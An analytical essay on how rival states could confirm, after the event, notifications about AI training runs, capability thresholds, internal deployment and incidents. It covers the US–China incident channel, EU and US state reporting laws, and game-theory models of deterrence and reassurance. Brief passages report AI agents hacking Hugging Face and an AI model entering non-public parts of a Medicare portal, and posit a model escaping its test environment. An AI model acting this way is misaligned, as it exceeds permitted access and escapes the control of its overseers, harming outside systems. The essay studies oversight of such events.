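# Confirming AI notifications after the fact

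## Notifications between states and the AI events they would cover

A notification is a message in which one state tells another that an agreed kind of event has happened or is about to happen. Diplomats class notifications as confidence-building measures, which rival states take to make their behaviour more predictable, so that neither mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

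*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI. The paper came out of a workshop hosted by the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing first among its measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Such measures are appealing partly because they are easy to start. They are often voluntary and need few parties, and states can revise them as the technology changes. States can also drop them easily, and Shoker and colleagues noted that governments are reluctant to join security arrangements that expose their own capabilities. A bare notification requires very little openness, so the receiving state has to find another way to check the claim.

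Missile launch notifications were easy to check, because each superpower had early-warning systems that would have detected an unannounced launch within minutes. Most AI development happens inside data centres, where outsiders can see little of it. If a state sends a false notification about this work, or none, its rival may find out only months or years later, when the developer releases the model or publishes a paper, a former employee talks, or a government admits it. It is an open question whether the prospect of such discovery keeps states honest, and how late the discovery can come and still give a rival some reassurance.

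### What an outsider can see

A notifiable event is one that an agreement or a law requires a party to give notice of. Four kinds of event are natural candidates for an agreement. The first is the start of a large training run, the computation, often months long, that produces a new model. Engineers measure the run's size, called training compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The second is the crossing of a capability threshold, a level of ability that the parties have agreed to treat as dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The third is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The fourth is a serious incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control or breaking into someone else's computers.

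| Event | Visible outside at the time | What can surface later |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Buildings, power use and chip purchases, but not what the chips are computing | A released model, whose abilities give a clue to the compute behind it; papers; staff accounts |
| Crossing a capability threshold | Nothing | Outside tests after release; the developer's safety reports |
| Internal deployment | Nothing, or an unexplained rise in the company's output | The developer's own disclosures; staff accounts |
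| Serious incident | Whatever reaches someone outside the company | Investigations; the victim's records; whistleblowers; late admissions |

A training run is the easiest of these events to notify in advance, because a company has to set aside the chips and money beforehand. It also leaves the largest physical footprint, but the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve existing customers, and the building looks much the same in satellite pictures in each case. An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds can estimate the largest run possible there, but can't tell from that number whether a run has begun.

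Even the developer may not know when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Shoker and colleagues pointed out that what a model can do is not obvious once training ends, and that new capabilities often emerge only through further safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The crossing therefore has at least two possible dates: the day training produced the ability and the day a test revealed it. States would have to choose one in their agreement, and the test date is probably better because a test leaves a dated record that somebody could later check.

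The start of internal deployment is even less clear. A company may let a few researchers try a model, then a department, then run thousands of copies as automated engineers, with no single day on which deployment starts. Nearly all the evidence available later is in the company's files and its employees' memories, so exposure depends more on insiders for this event than for any other.

Whether an incident can be confirmed afterward depends largely on whether it harms anyone outside the company. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July 2026. Hugging Face could at least investigate for itself. An outside victim does not guarantee prompt discovery, though. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal in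 June 2026, and according to the magazine Information Age, nobody told the Australian government until September. If an incident stays within the developer's own network, there may be nothing for outsiders to find.

### False notifications, missing notifications and delay

A false notification misstates what happened, for example by declaring a training run at a tenth of its true size. A notification is missing when a state fails to report a notifiable event. The government may be concealing the event or may not know about it, and a rival state cannot tell which on the day it happens.

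Later confirmation is evidence, found after the event, that a notification was true or that silence was justified. It is much easier to get for a notification than for silence. If a state declares a training run of a certain size and a model of about the expected ability appears a year later, the model is consistent with the declaration. But a released model cannot rule out other, undeclared runs.

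Exposure is the moment when a rival learns that a notification was false or missing. The time before exposure can have several stages. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment on 1 March. The developer notices on 20 March and tells its government on 4 April. The government notifies no one, and on 1 December a rival learns of the breakout from a former employee.

- The *exposure lag*, from the event to its exposure, is 275 days.
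- The *discovery delay*, before the developer itself knows, takes up the first 19 of them.
- The *reporting delay*, from the developer's discovery to its telling those it owes a report, takes up the next 15.
- For the remaining 241 days the government knows and says nothing.

Only that last stretch is concealment by the state, and the rival cannot work out its length from the total. On 1 December the rival learns that a notification was missing, but not whether the government hid the event for eight months or heard of it the week before. To find out, it would need something like dated internal correspondence. The difference matters for any penalty, because a state that punishes honest ignorance as if it were deceit gives the other side less reason to be honest.

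If evidence usually takes about nine months to come out, the rival has no later evidence about the most recent nine months. This unchecked period moves forward with the calendar, so waiting can make the rival more confident about older events but never eliminates the unchecked period.

### Why deterrence and reassurance come apart

Deterrence works if, when the event happens, a state that might lie expects to lose more than it gains by sending a false notification or none at all. Reassurance is a justified rise in the rival state's confidence that the first state is keeping to what it has declared.

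Late exposure can deter a state from hiding a training run, but it does little to reassure the state's rival. Suppose a hidden run would give a state a six-month lead but would be exposed after twelve months, and the penalty, perhaps the loss of a trade agreement, would outweigh the lead. A state that foresees this will notify. But if it miscalculates, or values the lead more than anyone supposed, its rival learns of the run six months after the lead has ended. The state is still penalized, but its rival had no protection while it was behind.

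A large penalty for deceit can give a rival some reassurance, but how much depends on how well the rival can estimate what the other side stands to gain. In AI such estimates are poor. Nobody can say with confidence what half a year's lead is worth, and a government that thinks such a lead is decisive will discount almost any later punishment. Penalties also can't make a government report something it hasn't heard of, although they may push it to question its companies harder. A rival worried about accidents as well as deceit therefore needs actual evidence, early enough to respond.

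If cheating is exposed quickly, a rival can adjust in time by speeding up its own work or tightening its defences, even if there is no formal penalty. That removes much of the gain from cheating, so early exposure tends to deter as well as reassure, without the punishment that late exposure has to rely on.

### The US–China incident channel

The most important existing arrangement is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. According to Lim and Kok, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May without formalising it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. China's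 commerce ministry described the AI session in that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The formal agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own version. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is a list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both texts, which appear side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text refers to "SI" ("super intelligence")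 incidents and a next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to "AI" incidents and an exchange "in" November. The difference in name is probably harmless, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Neither government defined an incident, which is a larger problem.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. Seven weeks later, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent still spoke of the channel as something the two countries were planning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).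 He wanted either government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

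The most specific public agenda came from the Chinese side, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss") by the commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian). Because the account is linked to China's state broadcaster, its list of what the talks should settle is a fair guide to official thinking, though it is not binding. The list begins with a common definition of "major risk" and of serious loss of control, followed by rules for notification: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should follow if a side fails to report. Deterrence depends on that last item, which neither government's September text covers. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November.

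It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI Dialogue planned for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that they had still not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. None of these accounts mentions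 a separate session of the AI Dialogue or a working channel, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. The safest reading is that the leaders discussed AI but the details of notification remained unsettled.

Analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that a notification mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agreed that such a measure would be easy to achieve, but asked whether anyone would use it effectively. His concern has some basis in past events. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade,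 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Even a fully staffed channel would cover only some AI events. Both governments spoke of incidents, and neither text provides for notice of training runs, capability thresholds or internal deployment. A state also has the most reason to notify the other when an incident has already crossed a border and the other side would notice anyway. The channel gives a government the least reason to report events it could keep secret, even though those are the events that most need a notification.

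### The Paris Call and the duties of developers

A broader group made a looser promise on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call does include companies directly, which Harjani thought was missing from the US–China plan. Without a deadline, though, it is difficult to tell when an alert should count as missing.

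Firm deadlines exist only in domestic and EU law, and they bind companies. The closest thing to notice of a training run is Article 52 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that mark, or of learning that the model will pass it. Because companies budget compute in advance, the duty can arise before training ends. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that the Commission published in 2025, sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up), ten for a death and fifteen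 for other serious harm.

In the United States, individual states set the deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers internal deployment indirectly, by requiring large developers to send the same office summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter incident deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at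 the same time. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called the first such requirement in any US state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The California deadline runs from discovery, so it limits how long a company can take to report an incident but not how long it can take to discover one. A company that notices an incident after four months and reports it two weeks later has complied. The Illinois audits may help, since an outsider will examine each large developer once a year, although annual audits are a slow way to find incidents.

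### From company to government to rival

Shoker and colleagues observed that most developers of foundation models are private, so many confidence-building measures will have to involve more than governments. A state can notify others only of what its developers tell it or what it finds out for itself. In the United States, California's Office of Emergency Services may forward an incident report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to. A developer could therefore report an incident to California on time without the federal officials who deal with Beijing ever learning of it, and China would receive no notification even though no one had lied.

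A rival also cannot easily use the companies' filings to check whether a government failed to send a notification. California exempts the incident reports from its public-records law. The state must publish annual summaries from 2027, but these combine the reports and remove the companies' names. A reader in Beijing might learn from a summary that serious incidents had occurred the previous year, but would find it much harder to identify one that should have led to a notification and didn't.

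The record of companies reporting to regulators is only indirect evidence of how states would treat each other. A company that hides an incident risks fines, lawsuits and action by a regulator with legal powers over it, but no comparable authority stands over a state. Their motives also differ, since a company may delay a report to protect its share price when its government would gladly have warned a rival, and a government may withhold what a company promptly reported because it wants to keep a lead. A government that relies on a company's report cannot notify anyone until it arrives, so a late report rules out an earlier notification. A prompt report shows that the government was able to notify other states, but not whether it would have chosen to.

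## What game theory says about deterrence by later exposure

A government that knows of a notifiable event can report it or hide it. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, the government compares what it would gain from secrecy with what it would lose if exposed later. Even a very simple model shows roughly how long exposure can be delayed and still deter hiding, and which assumptions that depends on.

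### The decision to conceal

Suppose a state secretly starts a large training run. Secrecy is worth b a month to it because its rival sees no reason to speed up. After L months (the exposure lag), the rival learns of the run with probability p and imposes a penalty of S. The benefit of secrecy ends then whether or not the rival finds out, because the state's lead has lost its value. The state discounts the future at a rate r per month, so a gain or loss t months away counts for e^(−rt) of its full value.

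Adding up the monthly gains over the lag, each discounted, gives a total gain of

b(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

and the expected loss is

pSe^(−rL).

The state conceals if the gain is larger than the loss.

If b = 1, S = 20, p = 0.8 and r = 0.02, the penalty equals the benefit of 20 months of secrecy, and a loss one year away counts for about 79% of the same loss today. With a 12-month lag, concealment has a gain of 10.7 and an expected loss of 12.6, so the state notifies. With an 18-month lag, the gain is 15.1 and the expected loss is 11.2, so the state conceals. It switches from notifying to concealing at a lag of about 14 months. These numbers are only illustrative, and the ratio of S to b could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

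A longer lag helps the concealer in two ways: the gain has more time to build up, and the penalty recedes into the future. The first effect is the larger one here. Setting gain equal to loss and solving for L gives the longest lag that still deters:

ln(1 + rpS/b) / r.

As the discount rate r approaches zero, this threshold approaches pS/b, which is 16 months in the example. So even a government that cares about the distant future as much as the present will conceal if the lag exceeds 16 months, because by then it will have gained more than the expected penalty.

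| Change to the example | Longest lag that still deters |
|---|---|
| None | 14 months |
| Discount rate falls to zero | 16 months |
| Discount rate rises to 0.05 a month | 12 months |
| Probability of exposure halves to 0.4 | 7 months |
| Penalty doubles to 40 | 25 months |
| A secret that never comes out keeps its value forever | 6 months |

Patience matters much less than the probability of exposure and the size of the penalty relative to the gain. In the other rows, the benefit of secrecy ends after L months, even in the one case in five where nobody finds out. In the last row, a secret that is never discovered keeps yielding b every month, which makes concealment much more attractive. The right assumption depends on the event. A lead in training compute loses value as rivals catch up, but a government may benefit for decades from keeping a deadly accident secret.

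### Exposure that can come in any month

A fixed lag is a reasonable description of exposure through a model's planned release. Whistleblowers don't keep to a schedule. Suppose instead that in every month of secrecy there is the same small chance h that the rival finds out, and that discovery both ends the gain and brings the penalty. The expected discounted gain is now b/(r + h) and the expected discounted loss is hS/(r + h). Both have the same denominator, so concealment pays only if

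b > hS.

The discount rate does not affect the choice here. Each month of secrecy amounts to a separate bet, in which the state gains b and runs a chance h of losing S. The gain and any loss fall in the same month, so discounting shrinks them equally, and a patient government makes the same choice as a short-sighted one. If the bet is worth taking in the first month, it is worth taking in every later month. With a fixed lag, the gain comes first and the penalty only at the end, so impatience favours concealment.

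With b = 1 and S = 20, the break-even chance of exposure is 5% a month, or an average lag of 20 months. If exposure were certain to come on a fixed date, the longest lag that deters would be about 17 months. Unpredictable exposure deters slightly better than scheduled exposure with the same average delay because it sometimes comes early, when the penalty is discounted less.

That result assumes that the secret always comes out eventually and that the state can't influence h, but in practice the state can lower h by telling fewer people. If 100 people know of a training run and each has a 0.05% chance of talking in any month, h is about 5%. If the state tells only 50 people, h falls to about 2.5% and concealment becomes worthwhile. Projects that need many people are therefore harder to hide, and a government planning to hide one will probably accept some loss of efficiency to involve fewer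 people.

A state that has begun to hide something can also confess. In the 12-month example, by month 11 it has collected almost the whole gain, and the penalty is one month away. If the rival imposes a penalty of only 8 for a voluntary admission instead of 20, confessing in month 11 is clearly better than waiting. But a state that plans this from the start gains 9.9 and loses 6.4 after discounting, so the lower penalty makes concealment worthwhile when it wasn't before. Setting an early expiry date for the lower penalty prevents this. If it expired after six months, a state that planned to confess at the deadline would gain 5.7 and lose 7.1.

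### Penalties that shrink or never come

These calculations hold the penalty S constant, which favors deterrence. A state that has secretly gained a lead may be harder to punish, because its rival may depend on its models or fear its cyber capabilities, and third countries may have bought its products. Suppose the penalty the rival can impose shrinks by 3% with each month of lag. Exposure after 12 months then no longer deters, since the gain is still 10.7 but the expected loss has fallen to 8.8. The longest lag at which exposure still deters drops from 14 months to between 10 and 11.

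Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that penalties would follow detection. In *After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961), he objected that the debate over a nuclear test ban concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. He argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response. His earlier RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), listed four possible consequences of a detected violation: a reaction of world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

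Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also saw a problem with restoration, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. If the injured country merely catches up, the cheater ends no worse off than if it had never cheated, and it keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inequality above, restoration ends the monthly gain b but leaves S at zero, so the cheater benefits from concealment at any lag above zero. A rival that responds to a hidden training run by starting its own is restoring, which limits the concealer's gain but never leaves it worse off for having concealed.

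Iklé argued that deterrence required the injured country to go beyond restoration, and to show in advance that it would. It would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, which is a sacrifice for the punisher too. He was pessimistic, partly because an injured government often has other long-term policies it doesn't want to jeopardize over one violation. The same worry applies to AI. A government that learns in December of a training run hidden in January may be in trade talks it values more than punishing something already finished.

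Roberts thought the tools had improved in the four decades since. Treaties had gained bodies to handle suspected violations, and governments had learned to aim sanctions more precisely. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But Roberts also described two difficulties Iklé had not foreseen. Countries not threatened by a violation show little interest in punishing it, and allies had come to distrust American evidence, notably after Washington failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. If an AI violation came to light through one former employee's account, reluctant allies could easily doubt it.

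States may also tolerate violations below a certain size. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models a state that learns about foreign espionage from the agents' choices in earlier periods. The state intervenes only when the spying exceeds a tacitly agreed threshold, and agents can moderate their spying to make discovery less likely. If notifications work the same way, S is zero for small lies and large only for egregious ones. A state could then understate its training runs by 20% every time without facing a response.

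An agreement could try to offset the concealer's advantage by making the penalty grow with the time a state stays silent. If the penalty in the example were 2 for each month of concealment instead of a flat 20, it would deter at lags of up to about three and a half years. But by then the penalty would exceed 80, and a rival that hesitates to impose 20 is unlikely to impose four times as much. A growing penalty therefore doesn't solve the problem Iklé described, which is the rival's lack of will to punish.

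Blandford (2011) noted in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that states rarely face direct sanctions for breaking international law, so the argument for compliance often rests on a vague estimate of damage to reputation. Legal scholars usually take that damage to be exclusion from future treaties, which looks small beside a military or technological lead. Blandford looked for greater damage in how a violation marks a state as a security threat. Iklé had made a similar point, that cheating removes doubts about a state's intentions and its rivals then stop relying on negotiated restraint.

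### Cooperation when information comes late

A rival can also punish by withdrawing its own cooperation. This requires no sanctions or allies, only a relationship that both sides expect to continue. Game theorists model such relationships as repeated games. The central results, called folk theorems, show that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation out of self-interest, because each expects the other to stop cooperating after a violation. The early versions assumed that each player immediately sees what the other has done.

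*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) drops that assumption. In its simplest case, the lag has a known maximum. Suppose two states decide every month whether to comply, and the truth about any month comes out within 11 months. The states can treat the calendar as twelve separate games, called threads, one for each month of the year. Each January's decision then responds only to what happened in earlier Januaries, and the same goes for every other month. By the time a thread comes round again, both states know everything relevant to it, so there is no delay within a thread.

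The drawback of this construction is that each thread moves slowly, so a player has to care about next year as much as it would otherwise have had to care about next month. At the discount rate used above, a payoff keeps about 98% of its value over one month and 79% over twelve. Cooperation of this kind can therefore survive an 11-month lag if cooperation without delay requires payoffs to keep at least 50% of their value from one round to the next, but not if it requires 90%.

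The paper's other theorems allow signals to arrive after any length of delay, and some never to arrive. For two players, cooperation survives if the signals that arrive are nearly always accurate and the chance that one never arrives is small enough. Long delay is therefore less damaging in theory than permanent secrecy. If one player is likely never to learn anything, the other has every reason to pursue its short-term interest. For noisier signals that are the same for everyone, the proof also requires the players to share what they have observed through messages that arrive faster than the signals.

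Several features of these models limit what they imply for AI. Every signal carries a time stamp, so a player who learns of a violation also learns when it happened. A former employee who says that the company ran a much bigger model "sometime last year" gives no exact date, and a rival may be unable to match the account to a particular notification. More importantly, the theorems show that for a fixed lag *some* degree of patience is enough, but not that any actual government has it. They also assume that the same game repeats indefinitely. A leader who expects to leave office in two years, or who thinks that the first state to build a much more capable AI will no longer need anyone's cooperation, may place very little value on the promise of future cooperation.

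Delaying information can even make cooperation easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a repeated partnership: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before the players receive accumulated information. If each player can see exactly what the other did, the three changes are equivalent and all favour cooperation. If the players see only imperfect signs of each other's actions, a lower interest rate still helps, but shortening the reporting lag makes cooperation harder when the rate is already low.

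Imperfect signs produce false alarms. Suppose a rival sees something suspicious, such as an unexplained jump in a data centre's power use, in 10% of the months when a state is honest and 60% of the months when it is hiding something. Let g be the state's gain from hiding for one month. If the rival reacts every month, hiding raises the chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points, so a penalty of 2g is enough to deter it. But an honest state is penalised by mistake in one month out of ten, and so loses an average of 0.6g a quarter.

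If the rival instead looks only once a quarter and punishes only if all three months seemed suspicious, hiding for one month raises the chance of a penalty from 0.1% to 0.6%, so the penalty has to be 200g. An honest state is rarely punished, and its average loss from false alarms falls by two thirds, to 0.2g a quarter, but the penalty is a hundred times larger. Players can threaten each other with that much only if they value their future relationship highly, which is why the result needs a low interest rate. The benefit comes from pooling weak signs, so it gives no reason to delay clear evidence such as a dated internal report.

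### Reputations for honesty

When a rival catches a state lying, the state loses credibility. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) builds a theory of diplomacy on this. The theory treats diplomatic messages as cheap talk, meaning that a state gives up nothing by sending them and nothing forces them to be true. They can still carry information because states deal with each other repeatedly, in different situations. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. An honest state therefore sometimes gives up a small advantage now so that others will believe it when more is at stake.

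Notifications fit this theory fairly well. A government whose AI agents have broken into a foreign network may badly need the other side to believe it was an accident. The more often a government expects to need this, the more its credibility is worth and the larger S becomes. But the loss begins only when the rival catches the lie, so a long lag lets the liar go on being believed. If the damage is also limited to the near future, as in Sartori's theory, a government might accept a year or two of disbelief in exchange for a large enough lead.

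Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined when a sender would make that trade. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge its reliability only by its conduct. A sender then benefits from building a record of accurate and useful information. Even a sender with hostile motives benefits, because it can use that reputation to deceive when the stakes are high enough. A long run of true notifications about minor matters is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

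Suppose a rival starts with even odds that a state is sincere, and believes that an insincere state would tell the truth in 90% of minor notifications. After ten true notifications, the probability that the state is sincere rises to about 74%. If the rival instead believes that an insincere state would always tell the truth about minor matters and save its one lie for a training run that could decide the race, the probability stays at 50% however many true minor notifications arrive.

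Delay lets a state gain more from exploiting a good reputation. If confirmation takes nine months and states exchange notifications monthly, a state can send nine false ones before the first is exposed, and it loses its reputation only once for all nine. The number of notifications sent before the first is checked therefore matters for deterrence as well as for reassurance.

A common answer is to begin with small stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a repeated cheap-talk game in which one of the two players controls how much is at stake. In this game, the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. An AI agreement could likewise start with minor incidents and add large training runs later. But nobody controls the stakes of AI development in this way, and a breakthrough or a disaster may come in the agreement's first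 year, before the parties have learned much about each other.

Concern for reputation can also silence an honest sender. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered a well-meaning adviser who fears that her listener will mistake her for a biased one. She has an incentive to say whatever distinguishes her from a biased adviser, true or not, and if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. A government might similarly withhold a true notification because it sounds self-serving, such as a warning that a rival's model caused an incident. Heavy penalties for false notifications would make withholding more tempting, so making S as large as possible isn't obviously the right policy.

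### Why silence is harder to punish than a lie

A false notification of a training run shows that the government knew there was something to report, but a government that stays silent may not have known. Economists have studied the same problem in companies that may be withholding bad news. If investors know that a manager has some piece of information and could prove it, they take silence as a sign of bad news. Managers with the best news disclose it, which makes those who stay silent look worse, so those with the next best news disclose too, until only the worst news stays hidden.

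Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explained why this often fails to happen. In Dye's model, a manager may have received no information and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell ignorance from bad news, so they mark the company down by less than they would if they knew the news was bad, and a manager with bad news does better by staying silent. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If managers know the value half the time, they will withhold any figure below about 41. This threshold falls fairly slowly as managers are informed more often, and is still about 24 when they know the value 90% of the time.

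Even after an incident is exposed, a government can plausibly claim it didn't know in time. Suppose a government hears of 60% of the serious incidents inside its companies in time to notify, and conceals a third of those. Out of every 100 incidents, it notifies 40, conceals 20 and doesn't hear of the other 40 in time. When one of the 60 incidents it didn't report comes to light, there is only a one in three chance that the government concealed it. A rival that punishes every missing notification will punish the government twice as often for incidents it didn't hear of in time as for incidents it concealed.

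If the rival instead demands proof that the government knew, and can find it half the time, the expected penalty halves. In the example at the start of this section, the longest lag that deters would fall from 14 months to about 7. Worse, a government would gain by not asking its companies questions, because the rival would then have no proof of knowledge to find.

Punishing all missing notifications would remove that incentive, but it would also harm honest governments. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) studied a related problem, in which a player announces what it intends to do before it is certain what will be feasible. Others see only the announcement and whether the player kept its word. The paper showed that such a player's reputation may be expected to decline even if it keeps every promise it can. A government is in much the same position if it promises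 to notify its rival of all serious incidents but its companies decide what to tell it.

A narrower promise would be easier to keep, and breaking it would be easier to punish. States could agree to send a statement every month, even when they have nothing to report, listing which developers they questioned, when, and what the developers answered. Governments that would otherwise have stayed silent would often have to make a claim about their own conduct, of which they couldn't plausibly plead ignorance. If a company's records later show that it reported an incident to the government on 4 April, and the government's April statement omits it, the rival has evidence of a false notification. A government could still choose its questions badly or be deceived by a company, but it would no longer gain by failing to ask.

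## How late confirmation can come and still reassure a rival

Whatever the penalty for hiding an event, a rival that wants reassurance has to learn of the event in time to do something about it. Let L again be the exposure lag, R the time the rival needs to respond once it knows, and D the time from the event until the concealed advantage becomes decisive, meaning that nothing the rival does afterwards can undo it. Late evidence protects the rival only if

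L + R < D.

Suppose a hidden training run would give a state a decisive advantage 18 months after it starts, and a rival needs five months to confirm the news, free up chips and train a competing model. The rival then has to learn of the run within 13 months of its start. Even an accurate report in month 15 would come too late. Response time is easy to underestimate, because a government has to believe its source before it acts, and its own training run can take months.

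### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used a related test for decades. Its standard agreement with states gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, as Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, recounts. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. What counts as timely depends on the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives these estimates and goals:

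| Diverted material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance in which they are based on a state that already has every facility it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under the guidance, the detection time should roughly equal the conversion time. That is too late by the test above, because L equals D, leaving no time for R. With plutonium metal, a well-prepared state could finish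 the conversion about three weeks before the detection goal runs out.

Governments have never fully agreed on how quickly inspectors need to detect diverted nuclear material. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described a wide range of views and noted that many member states were coming to care more about assurance that nobody had diverted material than about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA also accepts longer detection times in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had granted it the necessary wider access, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A state can therefore earn a later deadline, but only through inspections that look for undeclared activity as well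 as checking what it declares. Outsiders can't easily tell whether inspectors meet the deadlines. FDD, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2017 that the agency still set timeliness goals but no longer included the results in its annual safeguards report.

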